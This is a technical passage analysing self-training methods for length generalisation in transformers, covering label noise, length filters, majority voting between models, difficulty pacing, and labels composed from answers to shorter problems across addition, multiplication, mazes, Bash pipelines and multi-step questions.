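Label counts are a poor guide to what a model learns when it has time to memorise each label. In the networks studied in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, fitting the wrong labels suppressed the correct rule, even though the true answer was by far the most common label. With 113 possible answers and 80% random labels, 20% of the problems were labelled with the true answer and about 0.7% with each wrong answer, a much larger lead than 28% to 8%.

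These networks went through the same training set 200,000 times, while the main self-training run used a new self-label about fifteen times in its first round. That limited exposure may be partly why random labels do so little damage in the main run. If so, a loop with far more training per round could be less tolerant of them.

Memorisation can be harmless at low noise levels. It was harmless in Du and colleagues' addition model, apparently because the model only slightly adjusted the neurons it already used for addition. However, Du and colleagues expect generalisation to collapse eventually as the share of wrong labels rises.

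### Why more self-labels can make a weak model worse

The harm appeared at much lower error rates in Lee and colleagues' label-quantity experiment, where the weaker first models got worse results with more self-labels.

If training lasted as long as a round of the main run, the model saw each label about 77 times in the smallest set (10,000 labels) and less than once on average in the largest (1 million). With the largest set, it could therefore learn little from the mistakes except what they had in common.

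If the mistakes had nothing in common, the larger sets should have helped, because they also contained more distinct correct answers. Rolnick and colleagues found that with random labels, more data did improve accuracy at every noise level, until accuracy levelled off. The opposite result with self-labels is strong evidence that the models' own mistakes are systematic.

A few percent of wrong self-labels can hurt one model while another tolerates 80% random ones, partly because the errors enter at different times. The first case is the first round of self-training, and the second comes after eight rounds. The tests also measure different outcomes, since a model can lose some accuracy without crashing.

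How mistakes are distributed across problems could be just as important. Suppose that 5% of sums share a feature that confuses the model, and that the model skips a digit in 60% of them. Label accuracy is then 97%, but within this group, skipping a digit is more common than answering correctly. A model that learns the most common pattern for each type of sum will get the whole group wrong, and label accuracy will fall to 95% in the next round. It falls further only if the group grows, for example because longer sums are more likely to have the feature.

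This is again an illustration, and it isn't clear what such a feature would be in reverse addition, since carries don't seem to make errors more likely. An injection experiment could test the idea by moving a model's own mistakes onto randomly chosen sums without changing their form or number. If the mistakes then did less harm, some of the original harm would have come from their concentration on particular sums.

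## Filtering self-labels and pacing the increase in length

Without a filter, self-training on forward addition collapsed within ten rounds. When Lee and colleagues discarded suspiciously short self-labels before each round of training, the model learned to add 70-digit numbers. The filtered run got past the lengths at which the unfiltered one collapsed, so those sums weren't too long for the model to learn. The scatter plot included no such comparison, and this one is strong evidence that wrong labels caused the collapse.

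Without the true answers, experimenters have to filter self-labels by their form or by whether other models produce the same ones. They can also keep labels accurate by pacing the increase in length so that the model labels only problems it can probably solve.

### Discarding short answers

The length filter exploits the tendency of wrong answers to be too short:

1. Let $M_{r-1}$ answer a batch of new problems of the same size.
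2. Find $L$, the number of tokens in the longest answer.
3. Discard every answer that is more than $\delta$ tokens shorter than $L$, and train on the rest.

In symbols, the filtered dataset is

$$\tilde{D}_r = \{(x_i, M_{r-1}(x_i)) : |M_{r-1}(x_i)| \ge L - \delta\},$$

where the vertical bars denote the number of tokens. Lee and colleagues set $\delta$ to 2 for forward addition and 10 for multiplication.

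A tolerance of 2 is loose for addition. The sum of two 11-digit numbers has 11 or 12 digits, so if the longest answer in the batch has 12, the filter keeps every answer with at least 10. The self-label from the earlier example, 8275232687, has 10 digits and would pass. A tolerance of 1 would reject it but would still keep a 12-digit sum with one digit missing. About 60% of these sums have 12 digits when the numbers are random, so no tolerance can reject most answers with a single skipped digit without also discarding correct ones.

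The filter also misses wrong digits, because they don't change the length. Comparing answers with the longest one in the batch causes two more problems. If the model drops the same number of digits from every answer, $L$ shrinks too and the filter removes nothing. If one answer is three digits too long, the cutoff rises above the length of every correct answer. For addition, an experimenter could avoid both problems by using the known length of a correct sum, but the relative rule also works on tasks where nobody knows the right length in advance.

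The filter suits multiplication better because the model often leaves out whole steps there. Omitting a middle partial product and its running total shortens a 6-by-6-digit answer by at least 19 characters, well over the tolerance of 10. The filter has to compare only answers to problems of the same size. A 5-by-6 answer takes 110 characters in this format and a 6-by-5 answer takes 94, so the filter would discard every correct 6-by-5 answer from a batch that mixed the two.

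In forward addition, the filtered run had over 98% accuracy on sums of up to 70 digits after 60 rounds. By then the training data included every length up to 70, though only the sums of up to 10 digits had ground-truth answers. If errors in each digit were independent, 98% accuracy on a 71-digit answer would require about 99.97% accuracy per digit.

The filter's success is somewhat surprising given how loose it is. The collapse may depend on answers that lose several digits, which the filter does catch. Or the filter may not need to remove every mistake, since the label counts in the previous section suggest that a model can ignore a systematic error as long as the right answer remains more common. Lee and colleagues don't test which explanation is right.

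### Keeping answers that several models share

Majority voting compares the answers of separately trained models:

1. Train $k$ models with different random seeds.
2. Let all of them answer each new problem.
3. Keep a model's answer only if at least a set share $\tau$ of the $k$ models gave exactly the same one.
4. Train each model on its own surviving self-labels, and repeat.

For multiplication, Lee and colleagues trained five models and required four to give the same answer. For mazes, they trained three and required all three to match. This check needs several models because a single model would repeat the same answer every time.

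The models must agree on the whole output, which in multiplication includes the written steps. Voting can therefore catch errors that leave the length unchanged, such as a wrong digit in a partial product, but not a mistake that four of the five models share.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the effect with 5-by-6-digit multiplication. Five models trained only on problems of up to 5-by-5 digits averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers on which at least four agreed were correct. According to a footnote, the actual 5-by-6 training data came from later models, which had already gone through several rounds on easier problems in which one number had six digits. The figures therefore show how well voting can filter the answers of weak models, but they don't measure the quality of the labels in the successful run.

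By round 7 of that run, when training had reached 6-by-6-digit problems, accuracy on them was 13.7% without a filter. Length filtering raised accuracy, voting raised it more, and the two together gave nearly perfect results. With both filters, the models were almost perfect on problems up to 9-by-9 digits by round 31.

### What the vote discards

The rise from 31% to 93.3% doesn't mean that voting corrected the models' mistakes. It mostly threw them away, along with many correct answers. If five models are each right with probability $p$, independently of one another, then

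$$P(\text{at least 4 of 5 correct}) = 5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

For $p = 0.31$, this is $0.032 + 0.003$, or about 3.5%. Out of 50,000 problems, about 1,700 would keep a correct label. Collecting 50,000 correct labels would take about 1.4 million problems, each answered five times.

| Accuracy of each model | At least 4 of 5 correct | All 3 of 3 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 12.5% |
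| 80% | 73.7% | 51.2% |
| 90% | 91.9% | 72.9% |
| 98% | 99.6% | 94.1% |

This waste matters little in arithmetic, where a computer can generate as many new problems as needed, but it would matter more on tasks with a limited supply of problems. Voting also requires training several models, so a five-model vote takes about five times as much compute as a single run.

The table also shows why voting works better when length increases gradually. A four-of-five vote discards few correct answers when the models are already 90% accurate, but when they are mostly wrong it keeps almost no answers, and those it keeps may come disproportionately from easy problems.

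Majority voting usually requires more accurate models than these. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that voters' errors tend to cancel out if the voters are better than random guessing and their errors are uncorrelated. For a vote between right and wrong, that means being right more than half the time. Models with 31% accuracy can still produce good labels here because the filter can leave out problems on which the models disagree.

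### When the voters make the same mistake

The 3.5% figure assumes that the models succeed and fail independently, which is unlikely. Some multiplications are easier than others, so models trained on similar data will tend to get the same ones right, and the vote will discard fewer correct labels. If all five models solved exactly the same 31% of problems, the vote would keep correct labels for all of those problems. The share could in principle reach 39%, if exactly four models were right on every problem that any of them solved.

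The vote keeps a wrong label only when at least four of the five models write the same wrong solution, which happened for 6.7% of the surviving labels. If wrong answers were random, two models would almost never write the same 110-character solution by chance, and nearly every surviving label would be correct. The 93.3% result therefore shows both how useful the vote was and that the models shared systematic errors.

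Lee and colleagues found that most wrong multiplication answers were still too short in runs with majority voting, which probably explains why adding the length filter helped. If several models omit the same step, they can outvote a model that includes it, but the filter can remove their answer because it is too short.

When models share a weakness, voting can raise label accuracy overall while lowering it on the problems that trigger the weakness. In the previous section's example, 5% of sums have a feature that makes the model skip a digit 60% of the time, and label accuracy is 97% overall. Suppose five models all have this weakness, skip the same digit when they fail, and fail independently of one another. On these sums, at least four models agree on the wrong answer 33.7% of the time, but on the right answer only 8.7% of the time. Keeping only the labels that at least four models agree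 on lowers accuracy in this group from 40% to about 21%. Overall label accuracy still rises from 97% to 98.3%, because the vote discards most of the group.

Adding more voters doesn't solve this. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of the share of voters who are right. If $N$ voters are each right with probability $p$, and the average correlation between two voters' success is $\rho$, then

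$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

With no correlation, the variance shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. With positive correlation, it never falls below $p(1-p)\rho$. Five voters with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to $5/(1 + 4 \times 0.5) \approx 1.7$ independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only two. The formula doesn't distinguish between models that fail in different ways and models that give the same wrong answer, but only a shared wrong answer gets past a filter that requires agreement.

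How often models give the same answer depends on the task. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on multiple-choice questions that some models got wrong, those models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. A long arithmetic problem has far more possible wrong answers than a multiple-choice question, so models are much less likely to agree on one by accident. They may still agree because they make the same kind of mistake, such as stopping early.

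### Keeping the voters different

To test how much the voters need to differ, Lee and colleagues compared variants of their five-model set-up for multiplication. In the main version, each model started from a different seed and trained on its own self-labels in every round. When the models still started from different seeds but all trained on the same self-labels, they did worse on problems beyond the training range.

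Sharing the starting data made little difference, as long as the models used separate self-labels afterwards. Lee and colleagues suggest that 5 million starting examples provide enough variety. Voting therefore doesn't require a separate set of correct examples for each model.

One possible reason for keeping the self-labels separate is that it limits how far a wrong label spreads. When four of five models must agree, a problem that passes the vote has only one possible label, so the models' datasets can differ only in which problems they contain. If each model draws its own problems, a wrong label that passes the vote enters only one dataset. If the models share a dataset, all five train on the wrong label and may repeat the mistake together in the next round. The vote would then fail to filter it out, and an avalanche could continue.

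The experiment doesn't isolate this mechanism, since training on separate problems also makes the models differ in other ways. But it does show that different starting points alone aren't enough.

### Checking the answers to mazes

Mazes allow a comparison between voting and a program that checks answers. Lee and colleagues use mazes that are trees (networks without loops), so exactly one route connects any two nodes without visiting a node twice. Finding that route requires search, but a program can easily check a proposed route by confirming that every move follows a connection in the maze, the last node is the goal, and no node appears twice.

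Lee and colleagues filtered self-labels with an oracle, a program that checked the moves, the end point or both. Checking the moves worked much better than checking only the end point, probably because the goal is given in the problem, so a model can write it as the last node without having found a way there. When the oracle checks both, nearly all the wrong answers that pass are routes that enter a side branch and come back.

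Majority voting did about as well as the oracle, without access to the rules of the maze. In the runs that added hops, it kept label quality stable and let the models progress from 9 hops to 30. In the runs that added nodes, label accuracy stayed above 99.7%. The three models must therefore have rarely agreed on the same wrong route, unlike the multiplication models, which quite often agreed on the same wrong solution.

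The 30-hop result is less impressive than it may seem, because Lee and colleagues made the paths longer but kept the mazes at 30 nodes, which left the model fewer choices along the way. A 9-hop path passes through 10 nodes and leaves 20 where the model could take a wrong turn, while a 29-hop path uses all 30 and leaves none. The runs with more nodes are a better test of search, and voting worked there too.

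### Choosing how far to go in each round

Pacing reduces the number of mistakes the model makes by limiting how much harder the problems become, whereas filters deal with mistakes it has already made. Lee and colleagues call the lengths that a model can label accurately the "safe range". When they chose problems beyond it, label quality fell and later performance broke down.

Multiplication may need steps smaller than one extra digit in both numbers. Going straight from 5-by-5 to 6-by-6 digits worked poorly, so Lee and colleagues added 6-by-1 problems, then 6-by-2 and so on up to 6-by-6, along with the reversed sizes (1-by-6, 2-by-6 and so on). That takes six rounds, and each further digit takes one round more than the last. Getting from 5-by-5 to 10-by-10 therefore takes $6 + 7 + 8 + 9 + 10 = 40$ rounds, which matches the 41 in the paper if the initial training counts as a round.

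In the unfiltered copying and reverse-addition runs, the safe range grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so a fixed increase of one digit per round becomes unnecessarily slow. Lee and colleagues tried a faster schedule, in which each round draws problems evenly from every new length on which the model has over 99% accuracy. With this schedule, the model reached the same lengths in fewer rounds and with less training. In multiplication, a similar schedule cut the number of rounds needed for perfect test results on 10-by-10 problems from 41 to 19.

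Lee and colleagues suggest that this approach could make progress exponential. Suppose that the safe range is always a fraction $c$ of the digits gained since the start. If $n_r$ is the greatest length after round $r$, then

$$n_{r+1} - n_0 = (1 + c)(n_r - n_0).$$

With $c = 0.1$, a model that has gained 20 digits would need 15 more rounds to bring the gain to 80, compared with 60 rounds at one digit each. But this assumes the safe range depends on the length the model has reached. On the slow schedule, the length and the number of rounds increase together, so those runs can't show which one matters. If the safe range depended only on the number of rounds, the length would grow with the square of that number, faster than with a fixed increase per round but not exponentially.

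A more serious limitation of the faster schedule is that it relies on true answers. Lee and colleagues used a test set with true answers to find the lengths at which the model had 99% accuracy. The model still produced the individual training labels, but the true answers determined which lengths it would label. This guarantees that each round begins with nearly perfect labels, which would not be possible without the true answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

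In the abstract of the published version, Lee and colleagues attribute exponential improvement to filtering for correct examples. But the copying and reverse addition runs needed no filter on individual labels. Their speed-up came from choosing lengths according to true accuracy.

A practical version would need some other estimate of accuracy. The share of problems on which several models agree could be used, but it has the same weakness as voting. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that methods for estimating error rates from agreement usually assume independent errors and fail when models share errors. If five models all started dropping the same digit at a certain length, their agreement would remain high and the schedule would move on to lengths they couldn't solve.

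Some theoretical results support increasing length gradually. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that repeated self-training can extend the solvable length on one kind of task. In *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove that moderate steps in difficulty can help when a checker verifies the labels.

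### Pretrained models

The pretrained Llama models could follow a faster schedule than the small transformer. Lee and colleagues ran the accelerated version of reverse addition on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and both reached longer sums in fewer rounds than the 14-million-parameter model trained from scratch.

The Llama models also needed far fewer examples. Their initial training used 1,200 steps of 128 examples, about 154,000 in total, compared with about 10 million for the small model in the main run. Each later round used about 77,000 examples instead of 1.5 million.

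It is unclear how much of this advantage comes from size and how much from pretraining, because no large model was trained from scratch. The Llama models also kept their positional encoding, which the small model lacks, and were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Their pretraining data may have contained sums longer than those in the starting data, although probably few with reversed digits. The result still suggests that a model with a wider safe range can take larger steps, but the lengths in these runs were again chosen using true test accuracy.

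### A run that stopped at nine digits

Shin and colleagues tested whether the length filter and small increases in length would make direct self-training work in their own set-up, where it had failed completely on forward addition. They retrained two initial models on sums of 3 to 7 digits so that both could solve 8-digit sums. They then applied the filter with a tolerance of 2 and raised the length by either one or two digits per round, up to 23 digits.

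The filtered runs gained at most one digit. When the length increased one digit at a time, the models solved 9-digit sums after the first round but still hadn't learned any longer sums after 16 rounds. The self-labels for 9-digit sums were correct. From 10 digits on, most self-labels were wrong, and the filter couldn't remove the wrong ones because they had the right number of digits.

The models had accurate labels up to 9 digits but still couldn't solve 10-digit sums after training on them, so this failure didn't begin as an error avalanche. The models then produced wrong labels, but a filter that removed all of them would have left few correct ones to learn from. Voting would also have left few correct labels. If five independent models were each right on 5% of 10-digit sums, at least four of them would be right on the same sum for only about 3 in 100,000 sums.

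The result is hard to reconcile with the filtered run of Lee and colleagues, which also used forward addition, one-digit steps and a tolerance of 2. The models were also nearly identical in size and design, but the training differed in several ways.

| | Lee and colleagues | Shin and colleagues, steps of one digit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data | 2 million sums of 1–10 digits | 250,000 sums of 3–7 digits |
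| Training per round | 3,000 steps of 1,024 examples | 3,000 steps of 256 examples |
| New self-labels per round | 50,000, all of the newest length | 10,000 for each length from 8 digits up |
| Newest length's share of training | 50% | 29% in the first round, 5% in the last |
| Short sums in later rounds | True answers from the starting data | New problems labelled by the current model |

The shares for Shin and colleagues are based on the assumption that training drew evenly from all the examples in a round. Their models would then have seen about 220,000 examples of the newest length in the first round, compared with about 1.5 million in each round of the longer-running experiment.

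In the same set-up, models trained on labels built from answers to shorter sums reached at least 97% accuracy at every length up to 23 digits. A model can therefore learn long forward addition when most of its labels are correct, despite the smaller amount of training and the loss of the original true answers. Both could still reduce how far a model generalises beyond its training data, and this generalisation matters much more when the model has to answer the longer sums directly.

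The narrow range of the starting data seems the most likely cause. A model trained on only five lengths may learn a method that depends on each digit's position within those lengths, whereas training on ten lengths, including very short sums, could favour a more general method. The experiments of Zhou, Alon and colleagues on correct labels are consistent with this, since models trained on a wider range generalised further. But those experiments used reverse addition with index hints and much longer sums, so they don't establish whether the same is true of forward addition.

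Chance may also have played a part. Results in other addition experiments vary a lot between seeds, and Shin and colleagues had only two first models, so both could have generalised poorly by chance. Repeating their set-up with several more seeds, and changing only the starting data to 1 to 10 digits, would show whether the starting range explains the difference.

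## Building labels from answers to shorter problems

A model that can't add 10-digit numbers may still add 5-digit numbers reliably, and two correct 5-digit sums contain almost everything needed for a 10-digit label. A composed label is a label for a long problem, assembled from the model's answers to shorter ones. Shin and colleagues' filtered runs stopped at nine digits because the models gave too few correct 10-digit answers for any filter to work. Composed labels avoid this problem, but someone has to supply a method for splitting long problems and joining the answers, and the joining can introduce new mistakes.

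### Removing one digit at a time

Zhang and Parkes used this idea in SECToR (Self-Education via Chain-of-Thought Reasoning), which seems to be the first system in which a language model kept teaching itself addition for more than twenty rounds. They fine-tuned two pretrained ByT5 models, with 300 million and 582 million parameters, to add in two ways. In fast addition, the model writes the whole answer at once, in the usual digit order. In slow addition, it handles only the last column. It adds the two digits there, writes down the last digit of their sum and states the shorter problem that remains. If there is a carry, the shorter problem ends in "+ 1".

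The starting data contained correct examples of both fast and slow addition. Zhang and Parkes began with three-digit sums and added a digit each time the model scored at least 75% on fast addition and 100% on slow addition, in tests of 128 problems each. Self-training began once the model could do slow addition almost perfectly on sums one digit longer than any in training. Fast addition never extended that well. Even at the end of self-training, it wasn't perfect two digits beyond the training range, so the models never had the margin that made direct labels safe in reverse addition.

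To label a longer sum, Zhang and Parkes combined the two skills in a procedure they call simplify-then-guess:

1. Use slow addition to remove one column.
2. Use fast addition to guess the remaining sum, and attach the digits already found.
3. Repeat until there are $K$ guesses. Zhang and Parkes used $K = 5$.
4. Take the most common guess as the answer.

Here is how this might work for 52814307 + 31460925, with a model trained on sums of up to seven digits. The error in the first guess is invented for illustration.

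| Columns removed | Digits found | Remaining problem | Guess for the whole sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5281430 + 3146092 + 1 | 8275232 |
| 2 | 32 | 528143 + 314609 | 84275232 |
| 3 | 232 | 52814 + 31460 + 1 | 84275232 |
| 4 | 5232 | 5281 + 3146 | 84275232 |
| 5 | 75232 | 528 + 314 | 84275232 |

The first guess is missing a 4, but the other four guesses agree on the right answer. Voting therefore works well against mistakes in fast addition.

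Majority voting is less effective against mistakes in slow addition, because each mistake affects every later guess. If the model drops the carry when it removes the third column, the last three guesses are all 84274232 and outvote the two correct ones. A mistake in the fourth or fifth column would make only a minority of the guesses wrong. This explains why Zhang and Parkes required perfect scores on slow addition but accepted 75% on fast addition.

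They added a second check based on the fact that $a + b = b + a$. The model solves both versions by simplify-then-guess, and the pair goes into the training data only if the answers match. This catches mistakes that depend on which number comes first, but not mistakes that the model makes in both versions, such as skipping the same digit of the answer.

The model also has to generate new examples of slow addition. The wording of these examples differs between $a + b$ and $b + a$, so Zhang and Parkes compared the final answers the model reached from one simplification step. This check rejects many correct steps because the model later adds the remaining numbers wrongly, but that does little harm when new problems are easy to generate.

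Direct answers to sums one digit too long were wrong extremely often. Simplify-then-guess lowered the error rate, and the commutativity check lowered it further, to an average of two wrong labels per 10,000 during training. Zhang and Parkes plot the error rates for the first two methods but don't give the numbers.

### Where SECToR stopped

| | 582M model | 300M model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct starting examples | Up to 6 digits | Up to 8 digits |
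| Training failed at | 29 digits | 25 digits |
| Final accuracy near the limit | 98–100% up to 29 digits, 88% at 30, 52% at 32 | 98% at 24 digits, 91% at 25, 33% at 26 |
| Final accuracy of 0% | From 35 digits | From 27 digits |

These scores are for fast addition, on 100 sums of each length. The last saved version of the 582M model had trained on sums of up to 28 digits, so its success at 29 is only one digit beyond its training. Lee and colleagues summarise SECToR as going from 6 digits to 24, which combines the larger model's starting point with the smaller model's end point. Each column of the table comes from a single run.

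Zhang and Parkes attribute the end of training to accumulated errors, but the results don't settle this. The models saved before the failed round still solved shorter sums almost perfectly, so wrong labels had not yet damaged what the models had learned earlier. The average of two errors per 10,000 also doesn't show whether errors became more common towards the end. In slow addition, the model must copy both numbers exactly apart from their last digits, and it might fail at some length even after training on correct labels. Repeating the run with true answers instead of self-labels beyond the starting data would show whether the self-labels caused the failure.

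The paper also reports no training run without the checks, although Zhang and Parkes write that they demonstrate severe degradation within a few rounds if errors go unchecked. Their comparison of labelling methods shows that unchecked labels would often be wrong, but not what happens to a model that trains on them round after round.

This gap matters because they also blame avalanches for ending earlier attempts at self-training. One work they cite is *STaR* by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in which a 6-billion-parameter language model wrote step-by-step solutions. Zelikman and colleagues trained only on solutions whose final answer was correct, and they restarted from the original pretrained model in every round. On sums of up to five digits, the model reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds. They explain that improvement ends when the model stops solving new training problems, since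 it can't learn from the ones it fails. This limit comes from a shortage of correct labels, not from the build-up of wrong labels that occurs in an avalanche.

The collapse of unfiltered forward addition in Lee and colleagues' experiments is better evidence that checks are necessary. But they used a different model, which answered directly, so the collapse doesn't show how SECToR would have behaved without its checks.

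### Joining whole blocks

Shin and colleagues split problems into larger pieces and used a fixed program to join the model's answers. For addition problems, they cut both numbers into blocks at the same places and wrote the block sums one after another. For 613334355 + 889450024 in the first round, the model answered 6133 + 8894 = 15027 and 34355 + 50024 = 84379, and the program joined these into the correct label, 1502784379.

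In grid navigation, the model had to find a route through a row of rooms connected by corridors. The program joined the routes through each room and added the moves along the corridors. In the task of finding the longest run of repeated symbols, the program joined two strings and kept the longer of their runs.

After training on composed labels, the model solved the full problems in one pass. The table shows the average accuracy on sizes beyond the starting range, with direct self-labels for comparison.

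| Task | Starting size | Final size | Rounds | Direct labels | Composed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3–7 digits | 23 digits | 8 | 0% | 93.7% |
| Grid navigation | 1 room | 13 rooms | 12 | 0% | 80.9% |
| Longest run | 6–10 symbols | 83 symbols | 8 | 75.9% | 97.6% |

Accuracy fell below the averages at the largest sizes, to 80.0% on 23-digit sums and 47.0% on grids with 13 rooms. The composed-label runs in the comparison with length filtering started from more accurate first models and did better on addition.

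Larger blocks also change how far a mistake can spread. In SECToR, the label for a 28-digit sum depends on fast answers to sums of 23 to 27 digits, all of which the model learned from its own earlier labels. A mistake can pass from each length to the next, as in the direct loop. Shin and colleagues' blocks appear to stay close to the length of the starting problems, so even the label for a 23-digit sum depends mostly on short sums for which the first model had true answers. The current model relabels those short sums in later rounds, so mistakes can still enter the labels, but they don't have to pass through every length in between.

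### How composed labels go wrong

The simplest cause of a wrong label is an error in one of the shorter answers it was built from. Shin and colleagues tested this in grid navigation, where the joining rule is always valid because each corridor allows only one sensible sequence of moves. They stopped the initial training at different points to get first models of different quality, then ran the same twelve rounds from each. A model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended with an average of 80.9% on 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started with 79.9% ended with 19.4%.

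In the weaker runs, the model got an average of 21.4% of the component routes wrong in the first round, and 38.1% of the two-room labels were wrong. Independent mistakes would produce almost the same rate, $1 - 0.786^2 = 38.2\%$. By the last round, 77.1% of the 13-room labels were wrong, compared with the roughly 96% expected if each room still had an independent 21.4% chance of error. So unless the mistakes bunched in the same grids, single-room errors became less common over the rounds. The labels got worse because they contained more rooms, not because of an error avalanche.

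Correct answers to shorter problems can still produce a wrong label if the rule for joining them is invalid. Splitting 1160 + 2245 into two-digit blocks gives 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105. Writing these sums side by side gives 33105, but the correct answer is 3405. This rule fails whenever a carry crosses from one block into the next.

Such carries are common. If the numbers in a block are random and don't start with 0, their sum overflows the block about 60% of the time. Similarly, the rule was invalid for 60.8% of the problems in the first round without a filter. Longer sums have more boundaries, so label accuracy at the newest length fell from 38.0% in the first round to 3.2% in the last. The model's accuracy rose at first and then declined, ending at an average of 33.5% on 8 to 23 digits and 11.0% at 23 digits.

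The model's own mistakes contributed almost nothing to this decline, although it could easily be mistaken for an error avalanche on a plot of accuracy by round. In the last round, 83.5% of the composed labels were wrong, and the rule would have made 83.3% wrong even with perfect block sums. The labels got worse because the problems had more boundaries, regardless of what the model had learned from earlier labels.

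Shin and colleagues fixed this with a filter that rejects every sum in which a carry crosses a block boundary. Label accuracy then stayed above 96% at the newest length in every round. The trained model could still solve sums with carries across boundaries, even though the filter had removed such sums from the composed labels. Shin and colleagues suggest that the model learned to carry within blocks and applied this to other positions. That seems plausible if block boundaries fall in different columns in different problems. However, no carry in a filtered label can extend beyond its block, and results on random test sums seldom show whether the model can handle longer carries.

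In the search for the longest run, a composed label can be wrong when a run crosses the join. Joining 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six 1s, but the rule gives a length of four, the longest run in either part. A filter can reject strings like this by checking whether the symbols on either side of the join are the same. It discards about a tenth of the pairs and leaves very few wrong labels. But every run in the remaining labels already appeared in one of the parts, so repeating the process never produces the answers that the model needs to learn, which are runs longer than any in the starting data.

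The trained models failed on exactly these cases. When a run across the middle of the string was three symbols longer than any run in either half, accuracy was close to zero, with or without the filter. The overall score of 97.6% barely reflects this because such runs are rare in random strings. Shin and colleagues prove that when all accepted labels are correct, a model that never gives certain answers loses only as much training accuracy as the share of examples that require them. If that share is 0.1%, the loss can be as small as 0.1%. If no examples require those answers, training does not push the model to learn them.

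For both carries across blocks and runs across joins, the filter removes the examples on which the rule fails. The model still trains on carries that occur inside a block, but it never trains on a run longer than any in the starting data.

### When composed labels are more accurate

Shin and colleagues give a bound on how many composed labels can be wrong. It uses three error rates, all measured on the examples that pass the filter:

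- $\epsilon$ is the share with at least one wrong component.
- $\xi$ is the share for which the joining rule would give a wrong label even if every component were correct.
- $\rho$ is the share of composed labels that are actually wrong.

Their Proposition 6.1 states that

$$|\rho - \xi| \le \epsilon, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \rho \le \epsilon + \xi.$$

If all the components are correct, the composed label is the same as the one that perfect components would give. The two labels can therefore differ only when some component is wrong, which happens in a share $\epsilon$ of the examples. This holds whether or not the mistakes are independent.

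Let $\rho^{\text{direct}}$ be the model's error rate when it answers the same long problems directly. Composed labels are certain to be more accurate if

$$\epsilon + \xi < \rho^{\text{direct}}.$$

The comparison has to use the same problems, since a filter could otherwise make composed labels look better by discarding hard problems. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A wrong component doesn't always make the label wrong, and one example can have both a wrong component and an invalid join, so $\rho$ may be well below $\epsilon + \xi$.

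The accuracy of each component isn't enough to calculate $\epsilon$. Shin and colleagues give the example of problems with ten components, each correct 90% of the time, and a joining rule that produces a wrong label if any component is wrong. If all ten components fail on the same 10% of problems, 90% of the labels are correct. If each fails on a different 10%, every label is wrong. If the mistakes were independent, $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the labels would be correct.

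When five models make the same mistakes, a vote among them can pick the wrong answer. In composed labels, mistakes do less damage when the components fail together, because the same number of mistakes then makes fewer labels wrong.

More accurate labels don't guarantee a successful run. In unfiltered addition, 38.0% of the newest composed labels were correct in the first round and none of the direct ones were, but training still broke down later. A guarantee for the newly trained model needs a separate bound that also accounts for the amount of data and the quality of training.

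### Commands and questions

Shin and colleagues also tested composed labels on larger pretrained models, starting with Bash, a language for giving commands to a computer. A Bash pipeline passes the output of one command to the next. For example, `head -5 | sort -r` takes the first five lines of a text and sorts them in descending order. Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, first learned 119 single commands. Over three rounds, it then trained on pipelines of two, three and four commands, made by joining its own answers to the separate steps.

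The model trained on composed labels ended with 83–94% accuracy on pipelines of two to six commands, although it had never trained on pipelines of five or six. With direct labels, accuracy was at most 11% at every length. In the first round, 90.6% of the composed labels were correct, compared with 7.9% of the direct labels.

By the third round, 80.6% of the composed labels were correct, but a separate breakdown of the errors shows that only about 70% were correct for four-command pipelines. Longer pipelines offer more chances for a mistake, which would explain some of the decline. But from the second round on, the first component was the model's own answer for several commands at once, which it had learned to produce from earlier composed labels, so mistakes could pass from one round to the next. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes. Despite the label errors, accuracy on six-command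 pipelines rose by 21.4 percentage points between the first and third rounds.

The gains depended on which commands appeared in the composed examples. Shin and colleagues left 30 of the 119 commands out of the training pipelines but kept them in training as single commands. Average accuracy was 88% on pipelines with none of these commands, 73% on those with one, and 46% on those made up entirely of them. Correct answers for single commands evidently don't teach the model to combine those commands as well as the ones it saw in training pipelines.

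The other test used MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require two to four steps of reasoning. For example, to say when the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died, the model first has to identify King George III. Shin and colleagues split each question into the steps supplied with the dataset and inserted the model's answer to each step into the next question.

Here the composed labels were much less accurate. In the first round, they were correct for 44.8% of the questions with a 2-billion-parameter model and 65.2% with a 9-billion-parameter one, compared with 28.9% and 53.2% for direct labels. Most of the wrong labels in that round had their first error at the final step. Even so, three rounds of training on composed labels raised the larger model's accuracy on four-step questions from 38.3% to 51.5%. On average across question lengths, both models scored over 15 points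 higher with composed labels than with direct ones.

Direct training made little progress even though about half of the larger model's labels were correct. One likely reason is that a direct label repeats what the model would have answered. Direct labels can help if training on one length also improves the next, as in reverse addition, but otherwise they add little. A composed label can correct the model's direct answer. None of these runs collapsed, but three rounds are too few to rule out a slower avalanche.

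### Is the training needed?

If a problem can be split up, the first model could also solve the pieces at inference time, without any self-training. Shin and colleagues compared this with their trained models, which answered the whole problem in one pass.

| Task | First model, solving the pieces | Trained model, one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation, 2–13 rooms | 88.6% | 80.9% |
| Bash, 2–6 commands | 94.9% | 88.1% |
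| Addition, 8–23 digits | 23.2% | 93.7% |
| Longest run, 11–83 symbols | 87.9% | 97.6% |

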